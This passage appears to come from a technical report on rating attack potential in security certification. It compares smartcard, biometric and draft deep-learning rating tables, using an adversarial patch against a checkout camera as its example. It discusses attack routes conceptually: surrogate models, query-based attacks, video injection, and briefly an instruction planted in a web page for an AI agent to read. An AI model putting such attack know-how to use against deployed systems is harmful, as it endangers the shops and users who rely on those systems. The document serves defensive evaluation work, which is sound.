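Access in the shop raises a similar problem. Ten visits of five minutes on ten different days add up to less than an hour at the till, which counts as easy access. If the evaluator counts the ten days instead, access is moderate and the score rises by 3 points.

If calculations take up most of the month, an attacker could finish sooner by renting processors. CCMB would classify hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, so the time score might fall by 4 points and the equipment score rise by 4. But an evaluator who considers a rented processor readily available would score both time and equipment at 0, and the total for the first reading of the patch would fall from 8 points to 4.

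The table doesn't include an attack's success rate. CCMB allows evaluators to depart from the calculated rating if an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, but it doesn't set a threshold for how unlikely the event must be. Evaluators would therefore have to decide how to treat a patch that works in one video frame in ten, like the printed ones that Na and colleagues tested.

The generic total combines identification, in which the attacker works out the patch, with exploitation, in which someone uses it. If the first customer posts the finished pattern online, a second customer can print it and take it to the till the same day. The second customer needs no special skill, secret knowledge or equipment, so this attack scores 1 point, even if the patch scored 14 in the first evaluation.

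## Rating tables for smartcards and biometric recognition

Smartcard evaluators have long dealt with the problem of the copied patch. Extracting a key from the chip in a bank card or passport may take an expert months, but once somebody publishes the method, less skilled people can repeat it. Evaluators therefore rate both the effort of developing an attack and the effort of repeating it, using a table that replaces the generic one. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) lists two other internationally recognised exceptions to the generic table: hardware devices with security boxes, and trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor.

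### Separate points for the first attack and its repetition

The smartcard table comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance that European certification bodies share. The EUCC version is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A group of national authorities endorsed it in March 2025, but it becomes binding only when the European Commission adopts it.

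Identification is the effort of creating the attack, showing that it works, and producing a script, which is a step-by-step description that somebody else could follow. Exploitation is the effort of repeating the attack on another copy of the product, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using the script. ENISA calls this the worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods.

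| Factor | Steps, with points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, a day 1/3, a week 2/4, a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 (in exceptional cases) |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 0/0 if public, 2/2 if restricted, 4/3 if sensitive, 6/5 if critical; 9 for identification if the developer guards it even more closely |
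| Access to samples | Under 10 copies 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (identification only) |

The evaluator adds the two columns. A product resists Basic attack potential if the easiest successful attack scores at least 16. The thresholds are 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High. These are higher than the generic thresholds, so a total of 20 gives a different rating in each table.

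Time counts for more in the second phase. A month spent inventing an attack adds 3 points, while a month spent on each repetition adds 6. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) explains that a high initial cost deters attackers with small budgets, and a high cost of repetition stops an attack from spreading.

### One glitch, two totals

PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, publishes worked ratings that use the smartcard points. In one, the attacker disturbs a chip's power supply, clock or electromagnetic surroundings while the chip checks the signature on its software. If the timing is right, the chip skips the check and runs the attacker's program.

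If all the chips share a secret key that authorises new software, the attacker can read the key out of one chip and prepare a program that every other chip will accept. Otherwise, the attacker has to repeat the glitch on each device.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation with a shared key | Exploitation without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 3 | Up to an hour: 0 | Up to a day: 3 |
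| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total for both phases** | | **13** | **20** |

Both attacks take the same work to discover, but a chip that can be broken by the 13-point attack gets no rating on ENISA's scale, while one that can be broken only by the 20-point attack is rated as resistant to Basic attackers. ENISA might score the shared-key attack even lower, because its general rule gives no exploitation points once a master key common to all copies has been revealed.

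Scoring the checkout patch in smartcard points can make the evaluators' disagreement irrelevant to the camera's result. In the generic table, the camera failed every level under the first evaluator's score of 8 but could still pass AVA_VAN.3 under the second's score of 14. In smartcard points, the first evaluator's reading of the month's preparation comes to 6 (a month, a proficient attacker and standard equipment). The second's comes to 11, with an expert and restricted knowledge. If any customer can then print the pattern and use it within the hour, exploitation adds 2 points for standard equipment. The totals are then 8 and 13, and the camera gets no rating in either case.

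If the pattern instead works only in the shop where the attacker tuned it, and a proficient person needs up to a week to adapt it to each other shop, exploitation scores 8 and the totals rise to 14 and 19. On the second reading, the camera then resists Basic attackers. The result therefore depends on whether the pattern still works in another shop, which a laboratory can test.

### Samples, tools and the laboratory's head start

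The samples factor replaces the generic window-of-opportunity factor. An attacker may need many copies of a chip because the attack destroys some, works on only a few, or combines information from several. ENISA sets a limit beyond which getting enough copies is not practical. For a product with 20,000 copies, the limit is 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation.

This suits an attacker who buys chips and takes them to a workshop. It fits poorly for a customer who tries patches at a shop's till, where one camera is enough and the hard part is using it unobserved. The other document for special hardware, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), keeps window of opportunity as a factor alongside samples. It covers products such as tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours. It also divides the time by three when a computer can work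 unattended, since a computer runs 24 hours a day and a person works about eight.

Price often determines how equipment is rated. Tools that cost up to €10,000 normally count as standard, those up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything more expensive as bespoke. ENISA's examples for smartcards list a high-end graphics card as standard, so an attacker who computes a patch on one would gain no extra points for it.

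The definition of an expert is also more precise. A proficient attacker follows an existing procedure and adjusts parameters as a manual describes. Someone who can implement a newly published attack from a paper, or redesign a known one for a particular target, can count as an expert. Under this definition, the dispute over the patch depends on whether the downloaded program worked after a change of settings or somebody had to rewrite it.

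Laboratories often receive special samples to save time. Some let the evaluator run test software without the usual protections, and others contain a key the evaluator already knows. To avoid confusing this help with the attacker's position, the evaluator makes two calculations:

1. Estimate the effort for an attacker who has no such sample.
2. Rate the effort with the sample, and add points for how closely the developer guards samples of that kind.

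The lower total normally counts. The exception is an attack that would be impossible without the sample, if the sample is not public and the developer formally confirms that the function it exposes is unavailable on products in use.

A similar rule would help with neural networks. A laboratory that receives the weights of the camera's network can compute an adversarial patch in an afternoon, while an outsider has to train a surrogate model first. Rating both attacks would show how much of the score depends on keeping the weights secret.

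Smartcard evaluators also have a counterpart to the surrogate model. Some attacks use a neural network to recognise a key from a chip's power consumption. The attacker must train the network on a chip whose key they know, which may be a "sibling product", a similar chip sold with fewer protections. ENISA therefore requires the developer to analyse the threat from sibling products if the evaluator has relied on a special sample. Similarly, the camera's vendor might have to consider a cheaper camera that runs nearly the same network.

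### The group that keeps the table current

Slides by CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, give two reasons why smartcards needed their own table: attacks developed extremely quickly, and powerful ones were not necessarily costly. Both reasons apply to machine learning.

A standing group, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), maintains the smartcard method. Chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers have taken part. A Common Criteria (2013) version history lists five revisions of the document between April 2007 and May 2013, and the Joint Interpretation Library issued the latest version in 2024.

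One of the group's tasks is to agree when an attack is mature. Evaluators at first give points for the time and expertise that went into inventing the attack. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, they stop giving these points once a certification body has set a date and JHAS has harmonised that date. An unchanged chip can therefore get a lower rating in a later evaluation.

The published catalogue covers physical tampering, glitches, measurements of power consumption, attacks on random number generators and software attacks. An evaluator has to consider all the examples but need not carry out every attack. The public text only outlines the attacks, and laboratories have to ask the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and reference ratings. This keeps the details from criminals but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings are reasonable.

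Laboratories that agree on a rating table may still find different attacks. In 2019 ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wanted to compare the approaches of all ten laboratories licensed for a national scheme, so it had them attack the same open-source device. *Inter-CESTI* (2020) reports on the exercise.

The method works less well outside its original domain than its popularity suggests. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, complains that people use it for purposes it was not designed for because few other accepted methods exist. GlobalPlatform is an industry body for secure chips and software. The method fits connected devices poorly because they face remote attacks more than physical ones and their makers patch them regularly. It also handles attacks in several parts poorly. In O'Donoghue's example, taking over a phone's trusted execution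 environment required four separate vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 identification points.

GlobalPlatform has responded by forming a new expert group with its own catalogue and rating method. The group lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attacker needs. In *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, Thiebeauld (2015) argued that ratings need committees of technical experts, and that no such committee was active outside secure chips and terminals.

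### Masks, photographs and measured error rates

Biometric recognition identifies people by their face, fingerprint, iris or voice. It is the nearest precedent for the checkout camera because the component is usually a trained model and the attacker holds something up to a sensor. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a mask, photograph or other object to interfere with recognition.

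The ISO/IEC 19989 series, published in 2020, applies Common Criteria to biometric systems. Part 1 adds security requirements and instructions for evaluators, Part 2 covers how well a system tells people apart, and Part 3 covers the detection of presentation attacks. Evaluators measure how often known kinds of fakes get through and look for better fakes as part of the vulnerability analysis.

The biometric approach also separates identification from exploitation. BEAT, a European research project of the 2010s on testing biometric systems, drew up a rating table with a column for each phase, and ISO/IEC 19989 appears to keep the division. The split makes sense for masks because an attacker can develop the recipe on their own face, using a phone of the same model, but then needs the facial features of a particular victim. The rating therefore has to include how hard those features are to obtain.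 Photographs are often online, while a detailed three-dimensional scan is harder to get. A thief at the checkout doesn't have this difficulty, because anyone can buy the chocolates and the crisps from the shop.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to measure and report success. It groups the objects used in attacks, called presentation attack instruments, into species. A species contains instruments made in the same way, such as silicone masks from one recipe. For each species s, the tester reports:

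APCER(s) = fakes of species s accepted as genuine / fakes of species s presented

Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, evaluators calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) separately for each type, or species, of attack instrument. Suppose that a face recognition system accepts 2 of 100 printed photographs, 5 of 100 videos on a phone and 30 of 100 silicone masks. The average is about 12%, but an attacker can choose the instrument with the highest rate. Evaluators therefore report the highest rate among the species within a given attack potential as the result for that attack potential.

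The tester also reports how often the detector mistakes a genuine person for a fake, because otherwise a vendor could get a perfect score with a detector that rejects everyone.

Small tests leave considerable doubt even when every attack fails. After 100 independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting the camera vendor's claim of fewer than one misidentification in a hundred would take about 300 independent attempts with no successes. Successive frames of one video do not count as independent attempts.

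For smartcards, PSA Certified tells evaluators to count the time needed for a 50% chance of success, so an attack that often fails is rated as taking longer. That works when the attacker is alone with the chip and can keep trying. At a staffed till or a border gate, the first failure may bring a guard, so the success rate of a single attempt also matters.

### How FIDO sorts fakes by effort

The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless login, also certifies biometric components. It sorts attack instruments into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they need and by how hard the victim's features are to obtain.

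| Level | Effort | Examples for face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Little time or skill, everyday equipment, an easily found picture | A printed photograph, a photograph on a phone screen |
| B | More time, some skill and practice, better source material | A paper mask, a video of the person moving and blinking |
| C | Long preparation, extensive skill, specialised equipment | A realistic silicone mask |

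The laboratory uses the level to choose which fakes to make, and the product passes or fails on its measured error rate, not on a sum. The first version of FIDO's biometric requirements, from 2018, specified tests at levels A and B and allowed each species of fake to succeed in up to 20% of attempts. Later versions lowered the limit. A buyer can see both the level of effort tested and how often attacks at that level succeeded, which the smartcard total does not show.

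Because the list is fixed, vendors can train their detectors on the masks that laboratories use. If they do, a mask made of a new material may get through far more often than the reported rate suggests. Defences for language models failed in much the same way when Nasr and colleagues tested them with tailored attacks instead of old collections.

### Injected video

Someone opening a bank account from home usually films their own face with a phone. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into the app, for example through software that emulates a camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection attacks because the attacker presents nothing to the sensor.

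CEN, a European standards body, addressed the gap in 2024 with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. It distinguishes the injection attack method, which is the way false data enter the system (such as a virtual camera), from the injection attack instrument, which is the false data themselves (such as a video with the victim's face swapped in). Testers have to consider both together, because a perfect fake fails if the app detects the virtual camera, and a crude one may succeed if nobody checks the picture closely.

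The distinction matters for any model that receives pictures. An attacker who can inject pictures into the checkout system controls every pixel and no longer depends on a printed patch, so even faint patterns become usable. Most of the effort then goes into breaking into the connection between camera and network, which requires ordinary software security skills more than knowledge of machine learning.

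### What adversarial machine learning already has

| Support for the ratings | Smartcards | Biometric recognition | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of attacks | Shared, with reference ratings held by certification bodies | Instruments sorted by type and effort | Public lists of techniques, without agreed ratings |
| Expert group | JHAS | Standards committees and certification schemes | None with an established role in agreeing ratings |
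| Measured success rate | Converted into time or samples | Reported for each species | Common, but under differing conditions |

The catalogue of attacks on machine learning components still lacks standard ratings. NIST's taxonomy and ETSI's list of 20 techniques describe the attacks, and researchers often publish working code, which smartcard laboratories rarely do. But a laboratory cannot look up how many points a printed patch usually receives, or when the method behind it stopped counting as expert work.

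Machine learning's largest gap is the lack of an expert group to decide when an attack has matured and to settle disputes between evaluators. Researchers break each other's defences at conferences, but conferences don't make these decisions. The ISO/IEC project on deep learning, which takes smartcards as its model, would need such a group to keep its table up to date.

Success rates are the field's most common data, but researchers seldom report them as a biometric laboratory would. In the tests by Na and colleagues, the success rate for the most vulnerable fruit was more than twice the average. A report in the style of ISO/IEC 30107-3 would put the higher figure first if each target product counted as its own attack instrument species.

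Deciding what counts as a species is harder for patches than for masks. Two silicone masks made from the same recipe behave alike, so a hundred trials help predict how the next mask will perform. An optimisation program can produce a different pattern for every product, surrogate and starting point, and some work far better than others. Testers would first have to agree on how many patterns to generate and whether the attacker may keep only the best.

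## The proposed rating table for deep learning

ISO/IEC 25959, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, is a planned international standard that would provide a table for rating attacks on neural networks, like the one used for smartcard chips. It is still a working draft, and nobody has published the points it would assign. The public documents give the reasons for a separate table, some of the terms it would use, and the attacks a laboratory would concentrate on at three levels of risk. This is enough to work out which disputes over the checkout patch the standard could settle.

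### From a conference talk to a working draft

The agenda of the 2024 International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) lists a talk by Naruki Kai, "Evaluation of AI-Based Technology", given in Doha on 5 November. Kai works for IPA, the agency that runs Japan's Common Criteria scheme. In the announcement for the panel that followed, *Everything AI and Common Criteria*, the organisers wrote that current evaluation methods might not fully capture how secure an AI system is.

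The project entered ISO's work programme on 18 September 2025, according to the *ISO/IEC AWI 25959* page in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). ICCC's 2025 agenda shows that Kai spoke again in Songdo, South Korea, on 23 October. This was five weeks after the project entered the programme, so of the two talks, only the one in Doha could have helped launch it.

Eight national standards bodies supported the project, and eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States lead it, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for Rome on 1 October 2026. ICCC's 2026 agenda lists the speaker as Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, a Japanese company. Hidano and Kai are both project editors.

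The working draft reached stage 20.60, the end of a round of comments, on 25 February 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC WD 25959*. ISO's project page shows no later stage. The text must still go through a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final approval before publication. According to the October abstract, the editors were still developing the attack scenarios that the ratings will be based on, and further projects might test the ratings on a model product.

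### Thousands of papers to read

Before testing a product, a laboratory has to search public sources for possible weaknesses. For a neural network, these sources are mostly research papers. The proposal that BSI put out for comment gives the number of papers from 2022 to 2024 whose titles contain certain words.

| Words in the title | Papers |
|---|---|
| "adversarial attacks" | about 2,750 |
| "poisoning attacks" | 613 |
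| "deep learning privacy" | 568 |
| "buffer overflow" | 57 |

One evaluator would need about 34 weeks to read the 2,750 papers on adversarial attacks, at half an hour per paper. But the proposers point out that low-assurance evaluations should finish within a few months.

The comparison with buffer overflows somewhat exaggerates the difference. Programmers have known about buffer overflows for decades, and an evaluator can look up known cases in vulnerability databases and search for new ones with automatic tools. But no database has an entry for a network that the camera's vendor trained, so the laboratory has to start from research papers about attacks on other networks.

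CCMB's 2017 guidance already gives evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 a reason to skip some attacks, since it doesn't expect them to know particular conference papers. A laboratory that took this literally would save the 34 weeks but miss many of the known attacks. The difficulty of carrying out an attack would be a much better reason for skipping it than where it was published.

The proposers therefore want laboratories to filter papers by attack potential and drop those whose attacks require more effort than the chosen level covers. This filtering requires a rating for each paper. The proposers hope researchers will state the value of each factor in their own papers, but the 2,750 existing papers predate the table.

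Until authors supply these values, an evaluator in a hurry will rely on labels such as "black-box" in the abstract. These labels are unreliable. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the transfer attacks they compared depend on the vendor's training procedure, though this requirement is unstated. Dropping a relevant paper can let a vulnerable camera pass, which is a worse error than reviewing an irrelevant one for half an hour.

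The proposers find two faults in the generic table. It contains nothing specific to deep learning, so they consider it unusable for neural networks without changes or extra guidance. It also has four levels of attack potential (Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High), whereas the EU's Cybersecurity Act has three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high).

The mismatch in levels matters because a product can earn a "substantial" certificate under EUCC by resisting Basic attack potential. The lowest level of attack potential is therefore relevant to the middle legal level. The proposers promise guidance on matching the levels. Regulators could then use the table to agree on what each legal level means for a neural network.

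### Box labels, GPU time, queries and imperceptibility

The new table would keep the five generic factors but describe them in the vocabulary of research papers. The proposers give four examples of suitable terms:

- whether the attack is black-box or white-box
- how much computing it needs, measured in GPU time (hours on a graphics processor)
- the minimum number of queries to the model
- how imperceptible the attack is.

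The four terms are not assigned to specific factors. The box label clearly describes knowledge, but the other three could each belong to more than one factor.

GPU time could count as elapsed time or as equipment. Suppose one attacker needs 240 hours, or ten days, to produce the checkout patch on a single GPU. Another attacker rents ten GPUs and finishes in a day, which scores two points fewer for time in the generic table. A table that counted the 240 GPU hours would treat both attackers alike. It would need a reference GPU, because newer GPUs will do the same work in fewer hours. It would also need a rule against counting the first attacker's ten days again as elapsed time.

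The minimum number of queries falls whenever somebody finds a better method. An evaluator who still used the figure for the Boundary Attack after RayS appeared would have overestimated the effort by a factor of about 300, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The table would therefore need regular revision.

Imperceptibility could raise or lower a score. An invisible pattern is harder to compute than a visible one because the program has fewer changes to choose from, which is a reason to give more points. But there is also a reason to give fewer, because an invisible pattern is easier to use in front of a shop assistant.

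The evaluator can avoid this contradiction by asking how inconspicuous the attack has to be in that shop. In an unstaffed shop, the thief can use any pattern. If an assistant watches the tills, the patch only has to pass for a promotional sticker, and the evaluator can't determine whether it does by measuring changed pixels.

### The three tiers

The proposers illustrate the filter with three kinds of product.

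| Risk to users | Example | Laboratory concentrates on | Laboratory sets aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal image recognition that is not critical to security | Black-box attacks with little or no knowledge of the product | Attacks that train a model to generate adversarial examples or patches |
| Significant | Automated cashier | Physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world | Subtle digital changes to the picture |
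| High | Object detection for self-driving cars | White-box attacks with full knowledge, including the defence | Nothing named |

A phone app that sorts holiday photographs is an example of the low-risk tier. The proposers assume an attacker who knows little about deep learning, so they exclude attacks that involve training but still include those that use only queries. The Square Attack, for instance, requires no training or access to the model's internals, but it does require the model's scores, which an app may not display.

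However, the phrase about training can be read in two ways. It may exclude only people who train a surrogate model themselves, so somebody who downloads a trained surrogate would remain within the tier. Or it may exclude every attack that computes a pattern by optimisation, which would remove most research on patches. Two laboratories could therefore end up with very different reading lists.

The significant-risk tier suits the checkout in one respect, because a customer can't edit the camera's picture and the laboratory can therefore skip a lot of work on faint pixel changes. This holds only if the connection between the camera and the network is secure, since an attacker who can inject pictures there can use faint changes. The vendor would have to list that protection as an assumption or have the laboratory test it.

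Deciding which physical attacks count as successful is harder. Na and colleagues' printed patches hid products far more often than they disguised them as other products, and it is unclear whether Shrestha and colleagues' printed decals worked. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine learning systems, records digital and physical success rates separately, so that a laboratory does not mistake one for the other. The laboratory would still need to know how high the physical rate must be for an attack to count as successful.

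An attack may also lack a physical demonstration only because nobody has tried one. Researchers can turn many digital attacks into physical ones by optimising the pattern over different angles and lighting. Under the proposal, the laboratory does this work in the high-risk tier, adapting promising digital attacks to camera views, lighting and the position of the pattern. The table could rate the effort this conversion takes, but the significant-risk tier leaves out attacks for which no one has published the conversion.

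The cashier example doesn't specify what the attacker knows. A former employee with the weights and a customer without them can both carry out a physical attack, but attackers with the weights did far better in the digital tests by Na and colleagues. The proposal's white-box attacker has both the weights and the training pictures, and the tiers have no clear place for an attacker who has only the weights.

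For self-driving cars, the proposal calls for attacks that can break the product's defence or a similar one. This takes account of the defence, which many published tests did not. But a laboratory that only looks up what defeated a similar product could repeat the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in designers' own tests, so it should also design an attack for the specific defence it is testing.

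The proposed tiers have a structural problem because they don't build on one another. In Common Criteria, a product that resists Moderate attackers also resists Basic ones. But the proposal's low and high tiers sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge, while its significant tier sorts them by whether they are physical. A digital attack that needs only queries is included in the low tier, excluded from the significant tier, and possibly included again in the high tier. A product could therefore pass the tests for significant risk and still be vulnerable to an attack from the low-risk tests.

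The proposal presents the tiers only as illustrations. A finished table of points would remove this problem because each attack would have one total, and every level would include all the attacks below its threshold.

### When the weights are public

Placing white-box attacks in the high tier makes sense if full knowledge is hard to get. But if a vendor installs a free model from the internet unchanged, an attacker can download the same weights and architecture, and the training pictures may be public too. With the same program, patch and till, the former employee's afternoon patch then scores 4 points in the generic table instead of 11.

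A laboratory that followed the low-risk tier literally would then set aside the easiest attack on the product and concentrate on black-box methods, which can be far more laborious. At one query a second, the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues would typically take a month to do what an attacker with the weights can do in an afternoon. A cheap personal app is the sort of product for which a developer might use a free model unmodified.

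"White-box" describes the information an attack uses, while the knowledge factor is meant to measure how hard that information is to get. An evaluator could therefore list each piece of information the attack needs and award points only for the easiest way to obtain it. Public weights would earn no points, even if the attack needs all of them, but details of a secret defence needed for the same attack still could.

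Many vendors will probably train a public model further on their own pictures. The original weights then differ from the camera's, but they give the attacker a surrogate with the same architecture and some of the same training. The laboratory can measure how much the surrogate helps by computing patches on the public model and trying them on the camera.

A rating that relies on secret weights can also become invalid if the weights leak. Suppose somebody posts the vendor's weights online a year after the evaluation. The afternoon patch would then drop to the lower score, and an unchanged camera that had passed at AVA_VAN.2 would fail at every level. A certificate that relies on secret weights should therefore list those weights, so that a shop knows which leak would invalidate the rating.

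The labels may change before the standard is finished. The proposal's description of full knowledge closely follows the NIST taxonomy and adds the details of the defence. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of that taxonomy, focused on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. If the standard uses the labels without defining them, an evaluator could interpret an older rating using newer definitions.

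### When somebody else has written the attack

An unskilled attacker may not have to do the training that the low-risk tier assumes they won't do. *Foolbox* (2017) describes a public Python library of ready-made attacks. The user specifies what counts as success, such as making the model predict a particular wrong class, and runs an attack against the model. Some attacks work only with certain definitions of success, so the user needs a little understanding, but not the skill to invent the method.

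With a library like this and a downloaded model, a customer can compute a pattern without training anything. The customer still has to make the pattern work once it is printed and under the shop's lighting, and the evaluator who called the attacker an expert gave the extra points for that effort. AI agents that write code may reduce this effort too, because a layman can ask one to adapt a published program to a particular printer and camera. *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, ICCC's announcement for a panel at the 2026 conference, includes the calculation of attack potential among the parts of an evaluation that AI is reshaping.

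An evaluator should therefore rate the work that remains for the attacker. A paper may report weeks of training on a cluster of processors, but if the trained pattern generator is public, the attacker only needs to run it. If the released code no longer works, or was made for a different kind of model, the attacker must redo much of the original work. The laboratory can estimate the remaining work by giving the code to someone with the assumed skill and timing how long they take.

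The smartcard table accounts for copied attacks by scoring identification and exploitation separately. The proposal for ISO/IEC 25959 cites the smartcard work as its precedent but lists only the five generic factors and doesn't mention the two phases. The drafters may still add the phases. If they don't, a patch that took a specialist a month to develop could keep its high score even after the pattern is online for anyone to print.

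### What the new terms would settle at the checkout

Two evaluators who rated the checkout patch with the generic table could disagree on several points. The proposed terms would help with only some of them.

| Open choice | Proposed term | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attacker proficient or an expert? | None | Still open |
| Is the training procedure public or restricted knowledge? | Box label | Still open unless the label covers the procedure |
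| Do extracted weights score as knowledge, as effort or as both? | Box label | Still open |
| Does renting processors lower the score? | GPU time | Settled, given a reference processor |
| Do millions of queries on the attacker's own camera earn points? | Minimum queries | The number could earn points; the value of unlimited access stays open |
| Do ten short visits to the till count as an hour or as ten days? | Minimum queries | Partly settled, since ten tries are ten queries either way |
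| Does it matter whether an assistant notices the patch? | Imperceptibility | It would matter, but the direction is unclear |
| Is success in one frame out of ten enough? | None | Still open |
| Does a copied pattern get its own score? | None | Still open |

The most consequential disagreement is among those still unresolved. The two totals for the same patch, 8 and 14, differ by three points for expertise and three for knowledge of the product. None of the four terms defines expertise, and a label such as "white-box" doesn't show whether the vendor's training procedure is secret, so the verdict could still depend on the evaluator.

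The drafters could borrow the more precise definitions of expertise in the smartcard guidance. Evaluators would then argue about what somebody had to do to the program, which they can check in the laboratory's records.

The table needs an additional entry or a fixed threshold for success rates. The proposers could take either from existing practice, since biometric laboratories report an error rate for each type of fake and smartcard evaluators count an attack's unreliability as extra time.

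### From pictures to language models

The registered scope is a table for image recognition based on deep learning, with face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance as examples. Users may apply the standard to other fields "where desired". The October 2026 talk has a broader focus, according to its abstract, covering imminent threats to deep learning models, including large language models, and AI agents. The abstract doesn't mention a change of scope, so a table for language models is currently an ambition of the editors and not part of the project as ISO describes it.

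Not all four terms would transfer easily to attacks on language models. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page for an agent to read doesn't have to hide a pattern in pixels, so imperceptibility would need a new meaning, perhaps that the user doesn't see the text. Query counts transfer more easily. Expertise would become harder to judge, because a layman can paste a request that someone else spent weeks perfecting.

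The terms fit some attacks much better than others, even for images. The proposers mention papers on poisoning and privacy as part of the laboratory's search, and the October abstract adds model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. But all three tiers deal with fooling a trained model. A contractor who mislabels chocolates as crisps needs no queries and perhaps no GPU time, but needs access to the training pictures before the camera exists. Points for access to the finished product would not count that effort at all.

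Biometric laboratories already have methods for rating attacks on face recognition, and these overlap with the new table. For example, glasses printed with a pattern that makes one person pass for another are both an adversarial example and an object shown to a sensor. If the new table and the biometric one rated this attack differently, a vendor could choose the more favourable rating. The drafters will have to decide which table takes precedence.

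### ISO/IEC 26160 and other routes

A rating table doesn't tell evaluators what to ask of the vendor or what to do with the answers. A companion project, ISO/IEC 26160, is meant to supply some of these instructions. It would extend Common Criteria and its evaluation manual to products with AI functions, and the project page at ISO describes three kinds of content:

- Notes on how to apply the existing assurance requirements to AI. Assurance requirements cover what the developer has to provide and what the evaluator has to examine.
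- Notes for individual work units, which are the separate steps in the evaluator's manual.
- Security functions specific to AI, which the drafters are considering as a new class of functional requirements.

For the checkout camera, a note on assurance could require the vendor to document where the training pictures came from and who labelled them. A note on a work unit could specify how many patches the evaluator has to try before concluding that an attack fails. A functional requirement could require the camera to call an assistant when the network's answer is uncertain. These examples are hypothetical, since none of the notes' text is public.

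ISO/IEC 26160 is younger than the rating table. The vote on the proposal had closed by 16 November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26160*, and the project entered the work programme on 3 February 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 26160*. The same ISO working group is responsible for both the project and the rating table, so the drafters can make them compatible. Without shared instructions, two laboratories could use the same points and still disagree because one tried five patches and the other five hundred.

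Other groups are taking different approaches. The 2026 conference agenda lists a French proposal by the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the evaluation company Serma for evaluating products that contain AI. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a protection profile for machine learning systems, whatever kind of model they use. Its developers apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European cybersecurity standard. They contrast this method with evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model.

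This approach could handle some of the camera's problems without a special table. Stealing the weights from the device is an ordinary hardware attack, which evaluators have long experience rating. But the customer with a printed patch doesn't break into anything. If the assets include the correctness of the camera's answers, a tester still has to try patches and estimate how hard they were to make.

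## Whether a summed score measures the difficulty of an attack on a model

With both the generic table and the smartcard table, the evaluator grades several factors, adds the points and compares the total with a threshold. The total measures how hard an attack is only under certain conditions:

- A point for one factor stands for as much difficulty as a point for any other.
- Different evaluators give the same attack roughly the same score.
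- The effort stays the same for as long as buyers rely on the rating.
- The attack either works or fails, so the score can describe the effort of one that works.

### Whether the factors can be added

Adding points fixes how much each factor counts relative to the others. In the generic table, needing an expert instead of a proficient attacker adds 3 points, the same as extending an attack from one month to two. The expert adds those 3 points however long the attack takes, but needing an expert for six months is a much bigger obstacle than needing one for a day. Anyone pricing the attack would multiply the expert's hours by the hourly rate.

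A sum can stand for a product if the points are logarithms:

log(hours × rate) = log(hours) + log(rate)

On a logarithmic scale, doubling the time would always add the same number of points. In the generic table, going from one week to two adds 1 point, while going from two months to four adds 6, so the points for time are not logarithmic.

A more serious objection is that an attacker can often replace one factor with another. Queries can replace knowledge of the weights, surrogate models can replace most of the queries, a public attack library can replace skill, and rented processors can replace time. The score then depends on which combination the evaluator happened to try.

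A defender of the sum can reply that each total belongs to one route and that a product fails if any working route scores too low, so the evaluator should score each mixture separately and use the lowest total. This works as long as the evaluator finds the lowest-scoring mixture. If the first working attack scores above the threshold, the evaluator has to keep searching, and for a neural network there are many mixtures to try.

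The exchange rates can still decide which route counts as the cheapest. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, avoid them by comparing routes factor by factor. They work with ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, which offers an example rating method with the same five factors as Common Criteria. Under their rule, route A dominates route B if A can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of any factor:

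C(A) ⊇ C(B) and v(A) ≤ v(B) for every factor

Here C is the set of harmful outcomes a route can cause, and v lists the levels of the five factors. The rule needs no points, and its result agrees with every points table in which more effort never lowers the total.

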